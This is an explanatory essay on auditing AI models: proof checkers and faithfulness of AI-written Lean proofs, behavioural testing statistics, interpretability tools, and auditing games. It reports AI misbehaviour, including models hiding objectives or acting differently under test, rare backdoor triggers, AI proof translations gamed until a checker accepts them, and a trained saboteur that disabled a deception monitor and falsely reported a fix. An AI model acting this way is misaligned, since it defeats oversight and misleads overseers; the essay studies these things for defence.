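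*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment by Gopinathan that supports the same conclusion about checked software. He tested lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. He removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code had been verified, then had it attack the program. Over about 19 hours, Claude's tools ran the program more than 105 million times on altered inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in the Lean runtime, the software the program runs on, and a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

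A small kernel also makes mistakes easier to repair. Lean's developers could identify a missing check and add it within an hour, whereas nobody can repair an opaque neural network in this way. A formal proof stays the same while checkers improve, so anyone can run an old proof through a new version. A human referee would not reread a long proof every time somebody found a flaw in her reasoning. Lean's *Checker "official"*, a page of test results, shows the kernel of Lean 4.35.0 checking OpenAI's long formal proofs about fluid flow in about 11 minutes.

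Faults in proof checkers matter more now that AI systems write proofs. A mathematician honestly trying to prove a theorem is very unlikely to stumble on an obscure fault that lets her proof pass. An AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may well find one, whether or not anybody wanted it to cheat. An auditor who receives an AI-written proof should therefore use comparator and at least one outside checker, record the version of each, and check the proof again when a fix is released.

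She should also find out how independent the outside checker is. Carneiro's lean4lean can check Lean's entire mathematical library, but Lean's developers say that it comes directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its faults. It did share the kernel's July fault, although the developers believe it escaped the August fault that nanoda had. Carneiro hopes eventually to prove lean4lean correct, which would be a stronger safeguard than more testing. He observes that soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of and so never tested.

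### A correct proof of something else

A proof checked in Lean shows that lean-zip restores the original contents of any file under a gigabyte after compressing it. Taken alone, that statement would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged. A better checker would not help, because the proof would be correct, so somebody has to read the statement and notice what it leaves out.

Eigner and colleagues distinguish the *claim*, which the author states in words, the *artefact*, which the computer runs (such as a theorem written in Lean), and the *verdict*, which the computer reports. A good proof checker gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but no checker establishes that the artefact expresses the claim.

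Bastounis and colleagues found this problem in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer to its version of the question. OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen and published a written paper and a Lean version, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. But the steps in the Lean version don't always match those in the paper.

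One lemma concerns a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and the solution of an equation that involves F. To limit the size of m derivatives of the solution, the paper asks for limits on m + 4 derivatives of F. The reason is roughly as follows. F is a sum of waves, and taking a derivative multiplies a wave of frequency k by about k. If m + 4 derivatives of F have limits, its waves must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Solving the equation can multiply each wave by about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by kᵐ. Each wave then contributes at most about

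kᵐ × k × 1/kᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/k³

The number of waves with a frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the total is like the sum of k × 1/k³ = 1/k² over all whole numbers k. That sum is finite, as the lemma requires.

The Lean version requires m + 5 derivatives of F, which gives 1/k⁴ instead of 1/k³. The sum is still finite, but the Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same kind of conclusion. F has derivatives of every order, so the extra one probably doesn't affect the final theorem, but Lean has not confirmed the paper's lemma as stated. In a second example, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean version proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

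Bastounis and colleagues make no claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Their point is that the written proof still needs human referees, because Lean has checked a different one. They demonstrate this with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, although the argument the user had supplied was wrong. (At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the wrong factors give −1.)

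An AI system that revises its translation of a proof until Lean accepts it has little incentive to keep the original argument, even if that argument is sound, and none if it is faulty.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. Someone who only wants to know whether fluids can behave in this way needs a statement-faithful artefact, and can ignore the millions of details in the proof and read the final theorem and every definition it uses. A mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof, or use one of its lemmas, needs the artefact to be argument-faithful.

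Even a short formal statement can be hard to read correctly. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of an author who defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But by convention, Lean's command for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean will accept theorems about n as though n existed. This problem is easy to spot, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program could detect every case of this kind.

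Using other AI systems to compare the statements has not worked well so far. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code and 45,000 verified declarations. Its researchers had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AIs. Bastounis and colleagues report that Lean users soon found serious mistakes. According to Meta's paper, 56% of the target statements in one book had Lean versions, but Jack McCarthy, who examined them, could not find one without a fatal error.

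### Deciding what the author meant

Eigner and colleagues propose that people keep the decisions about meaning and leave most of the other work to software. Their procedure fixes the wording of each claim before any tool runs, so nobody can quietly replace the claim with an easier one. Each tool writes its own formal version from that wording, and an AI translates it back into plain language for comparison. An auditor can also change one assumption or number in the formal version and rerun the check. If the check still passes when the change should have mattered, the original check wasn't using that part of the claim.

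They tried the first stage on the claim that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if "0.37" means exactly 37/100 and true if it means a value rounded to two decimal places. Their software tested both readings. Lean and the Wolfram Language refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB was inconclusive on both. Only the person who made the claim could say which reading was intended.

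This was one of only two claims in the trial, and Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often their procedure catches mistakes. The same AI wrote the formal versions for all three tools, so any agreement among the tools could have come from a single misreading.

The number of AI-written proofs makes such checking urgent. In October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. The news site TNW counted 722 manuscripts, but Eigner and colleagues later reported 719, in 372 families. Neither source gives a reason for the difference, though OpenAI may have removed or combined a few files in its public repository after the first reports. According to the repository, about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. OpenAI warns that some of the others could have problems, and even the 42% need a reader who can tell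 whether each Lean statement matches the manuscript.

For an auditor of AI models, this second task is often the harder one. She could write "the program never prints this password" as a formal statement fairly easily, and a kernel could check a proof of it. But nobody has written a formal statement that means "the model has no hidden objective". Until someone does, she can't use a proof checker to verify that claim and has to find other evidence.

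## Testing an AI model by its behaviour

A model's behaviour is the easiest evidence to get. In a behavioural test, the auditor gives the model inputs and examines its outputs, without needing its weights or a formal statement of its objectives. People already rely on many devices without knowing how they work. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the example of doctors using electrocardiogram machines. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device.

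### Relying on a good record

Durán and Formanek (2018) make the philosophical case for this in *Grounds for Trust*. Under their computational reliabilism, people can rely on a process because of its record, even if nobody can follow its steps. One lucky success is not enough. In an example they borrow from Alvin Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is just luck.

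The example of Roxanne and her fuel gauge showed why this isn't enough. Durán and Formanek therefore add that a researcher who calls a method reliable must give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. They consider an expert's opinion weak support by itself. Verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements, provide better support. They admit that they can't say where the chain of reliable processes ends. Their view doesn't remove the regress of trust, but it shifts the question from the program's workings, which nobody can follow, to tests that people can improve.

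*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the view to machine learning, where it has less support. Scientists can check a climate simulation program against the equations they chose for it. Nobody chose equations for how a language model should translate a lease, so we have to judge the model mainly by its record on known cases.

### Which cases to count

A track record covers some class of cases, and the choice of class can change how reliable the model appears. Suppose the auditor checks the model's translations of 900 English clauses and finds 9 errors, then checks 100 Portuguese clauses and finds 20. The error rate is 2.9% overall, 1% for English and 20% for Portuguese. If the next clause is in Portuguese and concerns fishing rights, it is unclear which of these rates applies, if any. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise this problem for every theory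 that ties justification to reliable processes, because such a theory has to specify which process it means.

Almost any AI system looks unreliable when judged on a very broad class of inputs. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested image classifiers that recognised vehicles well in their usual positions, and found that they misclassified 97% of all possible poses. They labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough, for example. Such a classifier might do well on ordinary traffic, but a self-driving car also has to recognise a bus that has tipped over in front of it. Very narrow classes are no use either. The class "clauses exactly like this one" has one member, so the model's reliability on it is either 0% or 100%.

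An auditor has an easier task than the philosophers because her client has a use in mind. She can state which class of cases the claim covers and draw her test cases from that class. The average result is then meaningful, but she can't tell from it how far to trust the model on one unusual clause.

A system's success rate can also miss very serious errors because they are too rare to affect it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses an objection from Humphreys about such errors. If a program that identifies suspects from their faces has an excellent record and then places an innocent person at a crime scene, Humphreys thinks this one error can be reason enough to stop calling it reliable. Durán also gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software tried to store a number for horizontal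 velocity in a 16-bit space, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The same software had worked on Ariane 4, which followed a different path.

Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for calling a program reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Formal verification would have caught the Ariane fault, for example. This is a good answer for a rocket, but it implies that the flight record alone was not enough. An auditor can't yet formally verify most of what she wants to know about a language model.

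Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required success rate should depend on how serious an error would be. They use a well-known example of a driver who sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, because he remembers it being open on Saturdays. If a late deposit means a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open, but if it means catastrophe, he ought to check. Before testing, the auditor should therefore agree with her client on how often the model may fail.

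### Running the model at will

Shen builds these choices into what he calls a trust contract. It specifies the inputs, what to measure and what counts as success. The model is trustworthy to the extent that the evidence makes it likely to fulfil the contract. Shen then describes a ladder of access:

- Level 0: the person doesn't know that the model exists.
- Level 1: she knows about it but can run it only to a limited extent.
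- Level 2: she can run it at will on any input.
- Level 3: she can also understand how it works inside.

A contract covers only what the model does with certain inputs, so someone at Level 2 can measure everything it covers. Shen concludes that being able to run the model at will is enough to evaluate trust, even without understanding how the model works. He also thinks that on many real problems, understanding the model is not enough without running it. Programmers test complex software even after reading the code, and doctors want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work.

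The first conclusion follows from the definitions, which limits what it proves. A contract is by definition something one can compute from outputs, and "the model has no hidden objective" is not, so Shen would ask the auditor to replace it with something measurable, such as "the model never slips in a clause that favours its maker". She could then run any input and check the contract it produced, but with 10⁵⁰⁰ short prompts she could never run them all. Shen accepts that the effort may be enormous in practice, and that internal knowledge can be enough for simple models, as it was for the exclusive-or network.

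His argument works best for claims about how often a model fails on inputs that the auditor can sample. To test such a claim, she needs to know how many inputs to try.

### How much a clean run shows

Suppose she draws n contracts at random from the client's work, and the model handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

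(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

The last column of the table assumes that a person takes a minute to mark each answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Marking time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
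| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 25 working years |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can report that if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a failure. This doesn't mean the true rate is 1 in 1,000, since it could be zero. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower, because that depends on how likely a low rate was before the test.

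If she finds one failure, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The company may offer to fix the fault and let her continue testing, but the fix changes the weights, so she has to restart her count from zero.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many people use the model. A model that handles 10 million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day at that rate, and 10 times a day at 1 in a million.

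A program can mark the trials much faster than a person, but it will probably miss some failures. If it detects only 80% of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean trials becomes 3/(0.8n), so 3,000 such trials rule out only rates above 1 in 800.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 how quickly this becomes impossible for very reliable systems. Designers of aircraft software may have to show that it will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the failure rate, and so treats every possible rate as equally likely. If the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

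t / (t + s)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. The same reasoning applies almost exactly to separate trials, such as contracts. After 3,000 clean contracts, the auditor can be 75% sure that the next 1,000 will be clean, but 95% sure of only the next 158.

People can reach much higher confidence after a short test if they already had good reasons for confidence, such as a simple design or a proof. Most of their confidence then comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could establish this level of reliability by testing alone, but they didn't rule out that some software has it. An auditor has few such reasons for confidence in a language model before testing it, because nobody designed it in detail.

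### When the calculation fails

The 3/n rule requires independent trials. If the auditor writes 100 prompts and tests 30 phrasings of each, she runs 3,000 trials. But if the model always treats all the phrasings of a prompt alike, only 100 of those trials are independent, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

The test cases must also resemble the cases the model will be used on later. Shen describes how developers trained early medical models on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that the models would work at another. An auditor could make the same mistake by testing a model on last year's contracts just before the law changes.

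Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. Suppose the model adds a clause that favours its maker whenever a contract contains one particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so an auditor who tried three million at random would have roughly a 1 in 70,000 chance of finding it. The bound she calculates on the model's average failure rate would still be correct, because the clause would hardly ever appear by accident, but someone who knew the string could make the model fail every time.

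A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quoted a warning by the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam that evaluators are losing the ability to observe how models act when they believe nobody is watching. The article quoted no measurement of this.

The outside evaluators NPR interviewed were cautious too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research found it very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, thought people had not worked out how to test even the simplest AI effectively. Testing a whole system, or several agents together, adds more sources of variation.

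Yet they didn't think the tests were worthless. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce counted them among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen saw fairly strong evidence that current AI systems lack one motive for gaming a task, which is to serve some very long-term goal beyond it.

Evaluators often have too little time for long test runs. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to test the Astra model for five business days before its release. NPR reported that SecureBio got four, spread over six calendar days, and had to reduce the scope of its work. A voluntary standard for evaluators advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator would have to run almost six trials a second, day and night, to complete three million in six days.

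### Whether behaviour can show that something is absent

More testing time might not help verify some claims. In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that even excellent behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. They accept these tests for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or the presence of an ability. But a model that conceals an objective throughout the tests produces the same results as a model that never had one.

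This is decisive if the concealment is perfect. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one would always pass her tests. If a model with a hidden objective would always pass as well, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If it would pass only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

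A pass is evidence against a hidden objective whenever a model with one might have failed the test. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such models pass, which she can estimate only from models whose objectives somebody already knows. At the 64.5% miss rate of the chat-only agent in *AuditBench*, a pass would reduce her estimated probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 6.7%. At the best tool's miss rate of 42%, it would fall to about 4.5%. That tool used only outputs but beat the tools that read internal numbers, which is a difficulty for the view that these claims need internal evidence.

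Seth and Sankarapu are still right that such tests can't justify high confidence. A model's objective might be better hidden than the planted ones were, and the auditor couldn't measure how much better.

The table of claims also has no row for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though it has one for showing that a model has such an ability. This omission matters to regulators because even if a hundred attempts to bring out the ability fail, the testers may just not have found the right prompt.

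The paper's account of what governments demand is less convincing. California's SB 53, one of its main examples, requires a report on how the developer assessed catastrophic risks, and notice of critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu infer that the report would mean little unless the developer ruled out hidden objectives, but they quote nothing in the law that asks for this. They classified 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, but checked only four against the official text. They also acknowledge that many of these deliberately ask companies to document a careful process rather than prove a result. A company could therefore comply fully while readers thought its report showed more than it does.

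The proposed remedy is a trial scheme in which companies supply internal evidence alongside the usual tests. An outside verifier would try to reproduce the evidence and publish the outcome, even if the attempt failed. But the scheme accepts only claims that a model reliably behaves a certain way in a certain context, such as refusing to give detailed help with a biological weapon. Internal evidence might explain why the model refuses, and so give some reason to expect it to keep refusing, but the scheme would not determine whether the model has a hidden objective.

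Seth and Sankarapu don't assume the scheme will work. They think the strongest objection to it is that internal evidence might be just as fragile. They also say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence.

### What more access adds

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. They wanted auditors to have the model's weights, the numbers it computes as it runs, and records of how the company built and tested it. Seth and Sankarapu use an adapted version of this scheme, with a further level for state bodies with legal powers to inspect.

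| Access | What it lets the auditor do | What she may still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some queries, as an ordinary customer | Find examples of failures | Failures that filters hide, or that need many trials to find |
| Unlimited queries to a fixed version | Put a bound on the failure rate | Rare triggers |
| Company documents | Aim her tests at known weak points | Anything the documents leave out |
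| Internal numbers from each run | Compare runs that look the same from outside | What the numbers mean |
| The weights | Search for inputs that cause failures, and retrain the model | Failures that the search doesn't reach |
| Training data and records | See what the company rewarded, and whether test questions were in the data | Effects of training that nobody intended or recorded |

An ordinary subscription doesn't give a customer the access that Shen considers sufficient, because he puts a web app that limits the number of queries at Level 1.

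With the weights, she can search for failures instead of waiting for one to turn up at random. She can use almost the same calculation that adjusts the weights in training to find which changes to a *prompt* would make a forbidden output more likely. She then makes those changes and repeats the process. This may find failures that millions of random prompts would miss, though it could still miss one triggered by an eight-letter password if nearly correct guesses have no effect. She can also retrain the model briefly on a task it has always failed or refused. If it soon does the task well, it probably had most of the ability already.

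Training records can provide further evidence of a hidden objective. If they show that the company gave higher scores to contracts that favoured it, the auditor has reason to be suspicious even if she never catches the model adding a clause in the company's favour. The records can also show whether the training data included the contract law questions on which the model scored 90%.

Companies are reluctant to hand over weights, because a rival with a copy would have the whole model. One compromise is a sealed computing environment in which the auditor can run agreed tests but can't copy the weights. Seth and Sankarapu think this is already feasible for some internal tests on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the full range of internal tests on models with more than 400 billion. According to them, the main outside evaluators still produce mostly behavioural evidence, although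 the UK's AI Security Institute has had some internal access to a few models.

An auditor who can't get the weights can still ask for a document that Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model. It lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect in use and what they have done about them. The document doesn't make the network readable, and she has to take the company's word for much of it. But if the developers write that they expect trouble with long contracts, she can use her first 3,000 trials to test those.

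## Testing the tools that look inside an AI model

Suppose the company lets the auditor run its contract model on a machine she controls. She can then record the numbers the model computes while it drafts a clause. A single layer may produce thousands of them for every word-piece, so she needs an interpretability tool, a method that turns a neural network's internal numbers into statements a person can read. If the tool shows the word "deception" beside the clause, she has to decide how much to trust that label.

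Her answer depends on how the tool gets from the numbers to the word. The main methods are probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions. With each, she observes one thing and infers another.

### Probes

A probe is a detector for one concept. To make a probe for falsehood, a researcher collects sentences that she knows to be true or false, runs the model on each one, and records the numbers a₁ to aₙ that one layer produces. She then adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the score

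w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

is above zero for most of the false sentences and below zero for most of the true ones. After that, she can apply the probe to any text the model reads or writes.

The auditor observes the score, and she can count how often the probe is right on labelled sentences that its maker did not use. "The model knows that this clause is false" is an interpretation of the score. If the false sentences contained the word "not" more often than the true ones, the probe might only be detecting "not". She can check this with true sentences that contain "not" and false ones that don't, but only if she thinks of this explanation first.

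A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't act on. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, cites a clinical study by Basu and colleagues. They found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting a hazard in a model's internal numbers and seeing it reflected in its answers.

Even an accurate probe gives mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose it catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, it will flag 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is right.

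### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to list the concepts in a network without anyone naming them beforehand. It relies on the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many units, and using only a few directions at a time. If x stands for the numbers in one layer, the autoencoder approximates them as

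x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a direction and each z is the strength of that direction in x. Training adjusts the directions to reduce the error in this approximation plus a penalty that grows with the sum of the z's. The penalty keeps most of the z's at zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 directions for a layer of 2,304 numbers.

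Each direction with its strength is called a feature, and it needs a label. An AI model reads the passages in which the feature is strongest and suggests a label, such as "words expressing kindness". A second AI model uses the label to predict which of 100 other passages activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

The auditor can observe which passages activate a feature and how closely the autoencoder reproduces the original numbers. The label is an interpretation, and so is the assumption that the network itself works with these directions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and their values are (3, 4). If the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), there are at least two exact descriptions:

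- 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with strengths that add up to 7
- 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 5

The penalty favours the second description because it uses one feature instead of two. But the network may be combining two separate concepts that often occur together. Reproducing (3, 4) perfectly doesn't show which description is right.

### Changing a value and watching the output

The third method is to change an internal number or a feature and let the model continue. In one standard test, a model completes a sentence about where Paris is. Researchers replace some of the features it computed for "Paris" with those it computed for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language people speak there.

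The auditor compares the output with and without the change. Since nothing else differs, she knows the change caused any difference in the output, which neither a probe nor an autoencoder can show by itself. If she reports that the features she replaced mean "country", that is still her interpretation. A large change may also push the network into a state that no real text would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

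OpenAI's researchers had stronger evidence for their quotation-mark circuit because they tested the circuit on its own and also tested the model with the circuit removed.

### Running the tools on a scrambled network

Robert Wood discredited N-rays by removing the prism and seeing that the readings stayed the same. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test on interpretability tools that are meant to highlight the parts of a picture an image classifier relied on. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, which wiped out everything it had learned, and ran the tools again. With some tools, the highlights hardly changed. These tools were mostly tracing edges in the picture, which are there whether or not the classifier has learned anything.

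Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. In many settings, the feature labels scored about as well as those from the trained models. A high label score therefore doesn't show that a feature comes from anything the model learned.

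Scrambled models can have readable features because language has a structure of its own. A scrambled model still starts from the same numbers each time the word "Tuesday" appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday". When Heap and colleagues gave every word new random numbers at each appearance, the label scores fell almost to chance. They also found signs, which the usual scores don't measure, that autoencoders do detect the effects of training. In trained models, the features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in scrambled models they mostly responded to only one or a few.

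Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They set each autoencoder to look for exactly that many. When all the directions were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data. In a more realistic version, some directions appeared in one sample in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. The best design then recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones.

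This is a problem for an auditor looking for a hidden objective that affects one contract in 10,000. If she has some idea what the objective might be, she can improve her chances by training the autoencoder on text where she would expect it to matter.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders for real language models with versions that they had kept partly random:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
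| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing the layer's numbers | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The large number of features helps explain the third result. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will roughly line up with almost any concept. They will still line up when the auditor tries new sentences, so new examples won't expose the problem.

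The comparison makes the random versions look slightly better than they are. The version that scored 0.79 could turn each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the researchers kept the directions completely fixed, the score for reproducing the numbers fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6, so training evidently helps. But good scores on these tests don't prove that a tool's features are the ones the model uses, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

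The auditor can ask the maker of any such tool for its results on a scrambled copy of the same model. If the label "deception" appears about as often in those results as in the results for the original model, she should ignore the label.

### Auditing games

Running a tool on a scrambled network shows what it reports when there is nothing to find. Researchers also test whether the tool can find something real by playing auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to discover it.

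Three of the four human teams succeeded in the 2025 game. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. One failure is too little evidence that access made the difference. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a larger trial of the same game, played by an AI agent that could be run many times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run it found that the model recommended bottled water too often, and followed this clue towards the hidden goal.

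The agent won 13% of its single runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies at once and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. More runs would help even without combining the findings. If runs are independent, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 75%. But somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

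Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. Interpretability tools did less well in *AuditBench*, perhaps partly because a good tool doesn't always help the person or agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without the agent and checked whether its output was enough to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools passed this check but barely improved the agent's results. The agent often used a tool five or ten times and then went back to chatting with the model. In other cases it followed a false lead, or saw the planted behaviour and took it for an ordinary quirk.

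An auditor reading a tool's advertised success rate should check whether it was measured for the tool alone or for an auditor using it, because the rate for the tool alone may be much higher.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these success rates come from tests on flaws that researchers planted, and a flaw that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by testing tools on behaviour that nobody had planted.

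An AI investigator searched models' answers for odd ones and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the names "max" and "min" probably caused the error.

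The researchers then showed a second AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. It made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with the help of one of three tools that read the first model's internal numbers. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two were AI models trained to describe such numbers in ordinary English or to answer questions about them. None of the tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers used predictors from two other companies.

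Karvonen and colleagues had helped to build two of these tools, so they had little reason to hope for this result.

They suggest that the contrast with auditing games arises because a planted flaw often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained some models to argue subtly against AI regulation, and with one training method the agent never discovered this by chatting. But while the model was answering general questions, the autoencoder listed features such as "AI governance and oversight", which gave the agent a topic to ask about. When Gemma misread the function, however, the cause was already in the prompt. A tool that displays "maximum" beside a function with an input called "max" adds no new information. To be useful, its output would have to identify the name as the cause of the mistake. An AI judge found that one tool's output identified the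 cause in this way for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The test was limited to tools that only read internal numbers, because letting the predictor change them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Every behaviour in the test also had a cause that somebody could find by editing the prompt, and an auditor with access to the model would do that instead. She needs internal tools most when no such edit exists, for instance to learn whether the model behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones. This seems reasonable, though a tool could be poor at explaining misread code and still be good at detecting that a model has recognised a test.

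How easily tools can find a planted flaw also depends on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) used seven methods to plant behaviours in 61 small models. The method made a large difference, even after they allowed for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. When they mixed the planted examples into a model's ordinary training instead of adding them at the end, the behaviour was often harder to find. In *AuditBench*, too, models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples.

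Researchers could respond by making their planted flaws more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of realism and finds that they correlate with how the models fare in audits. It warns that the correlation may not be causal, and that people could train models to score well on the measures without making the models more realistic.

For now, the auditor should probably treat a success rate on planted flaws as optimistic. If she can choose, she should prefer a rate measured on models whose makers mixed the flaw into ordinary training.

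### AI systems as auditors

An AI agent can read far more than a person, but it may lose what it has found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work. They mixed these with two harmless versions and gave all five to a human auditor who did not know which was which. The auditor worked with an AI agent that had already produced about 2,100 test conversations.

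In one conversation, a model was asked to repair a crashing program that watches other AI systems for deception. The model deleted the patterns the program looked for, which left the program unable to detect anything, and reported that it had fixed the problem.

The human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's own summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three. It had usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but averaging hid those scores. Suppose a model scores 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour in 995 conversations and 10 in the other five. Its average is 2.04, barely higher than that of a model that always scores 2. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the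 highest scores.

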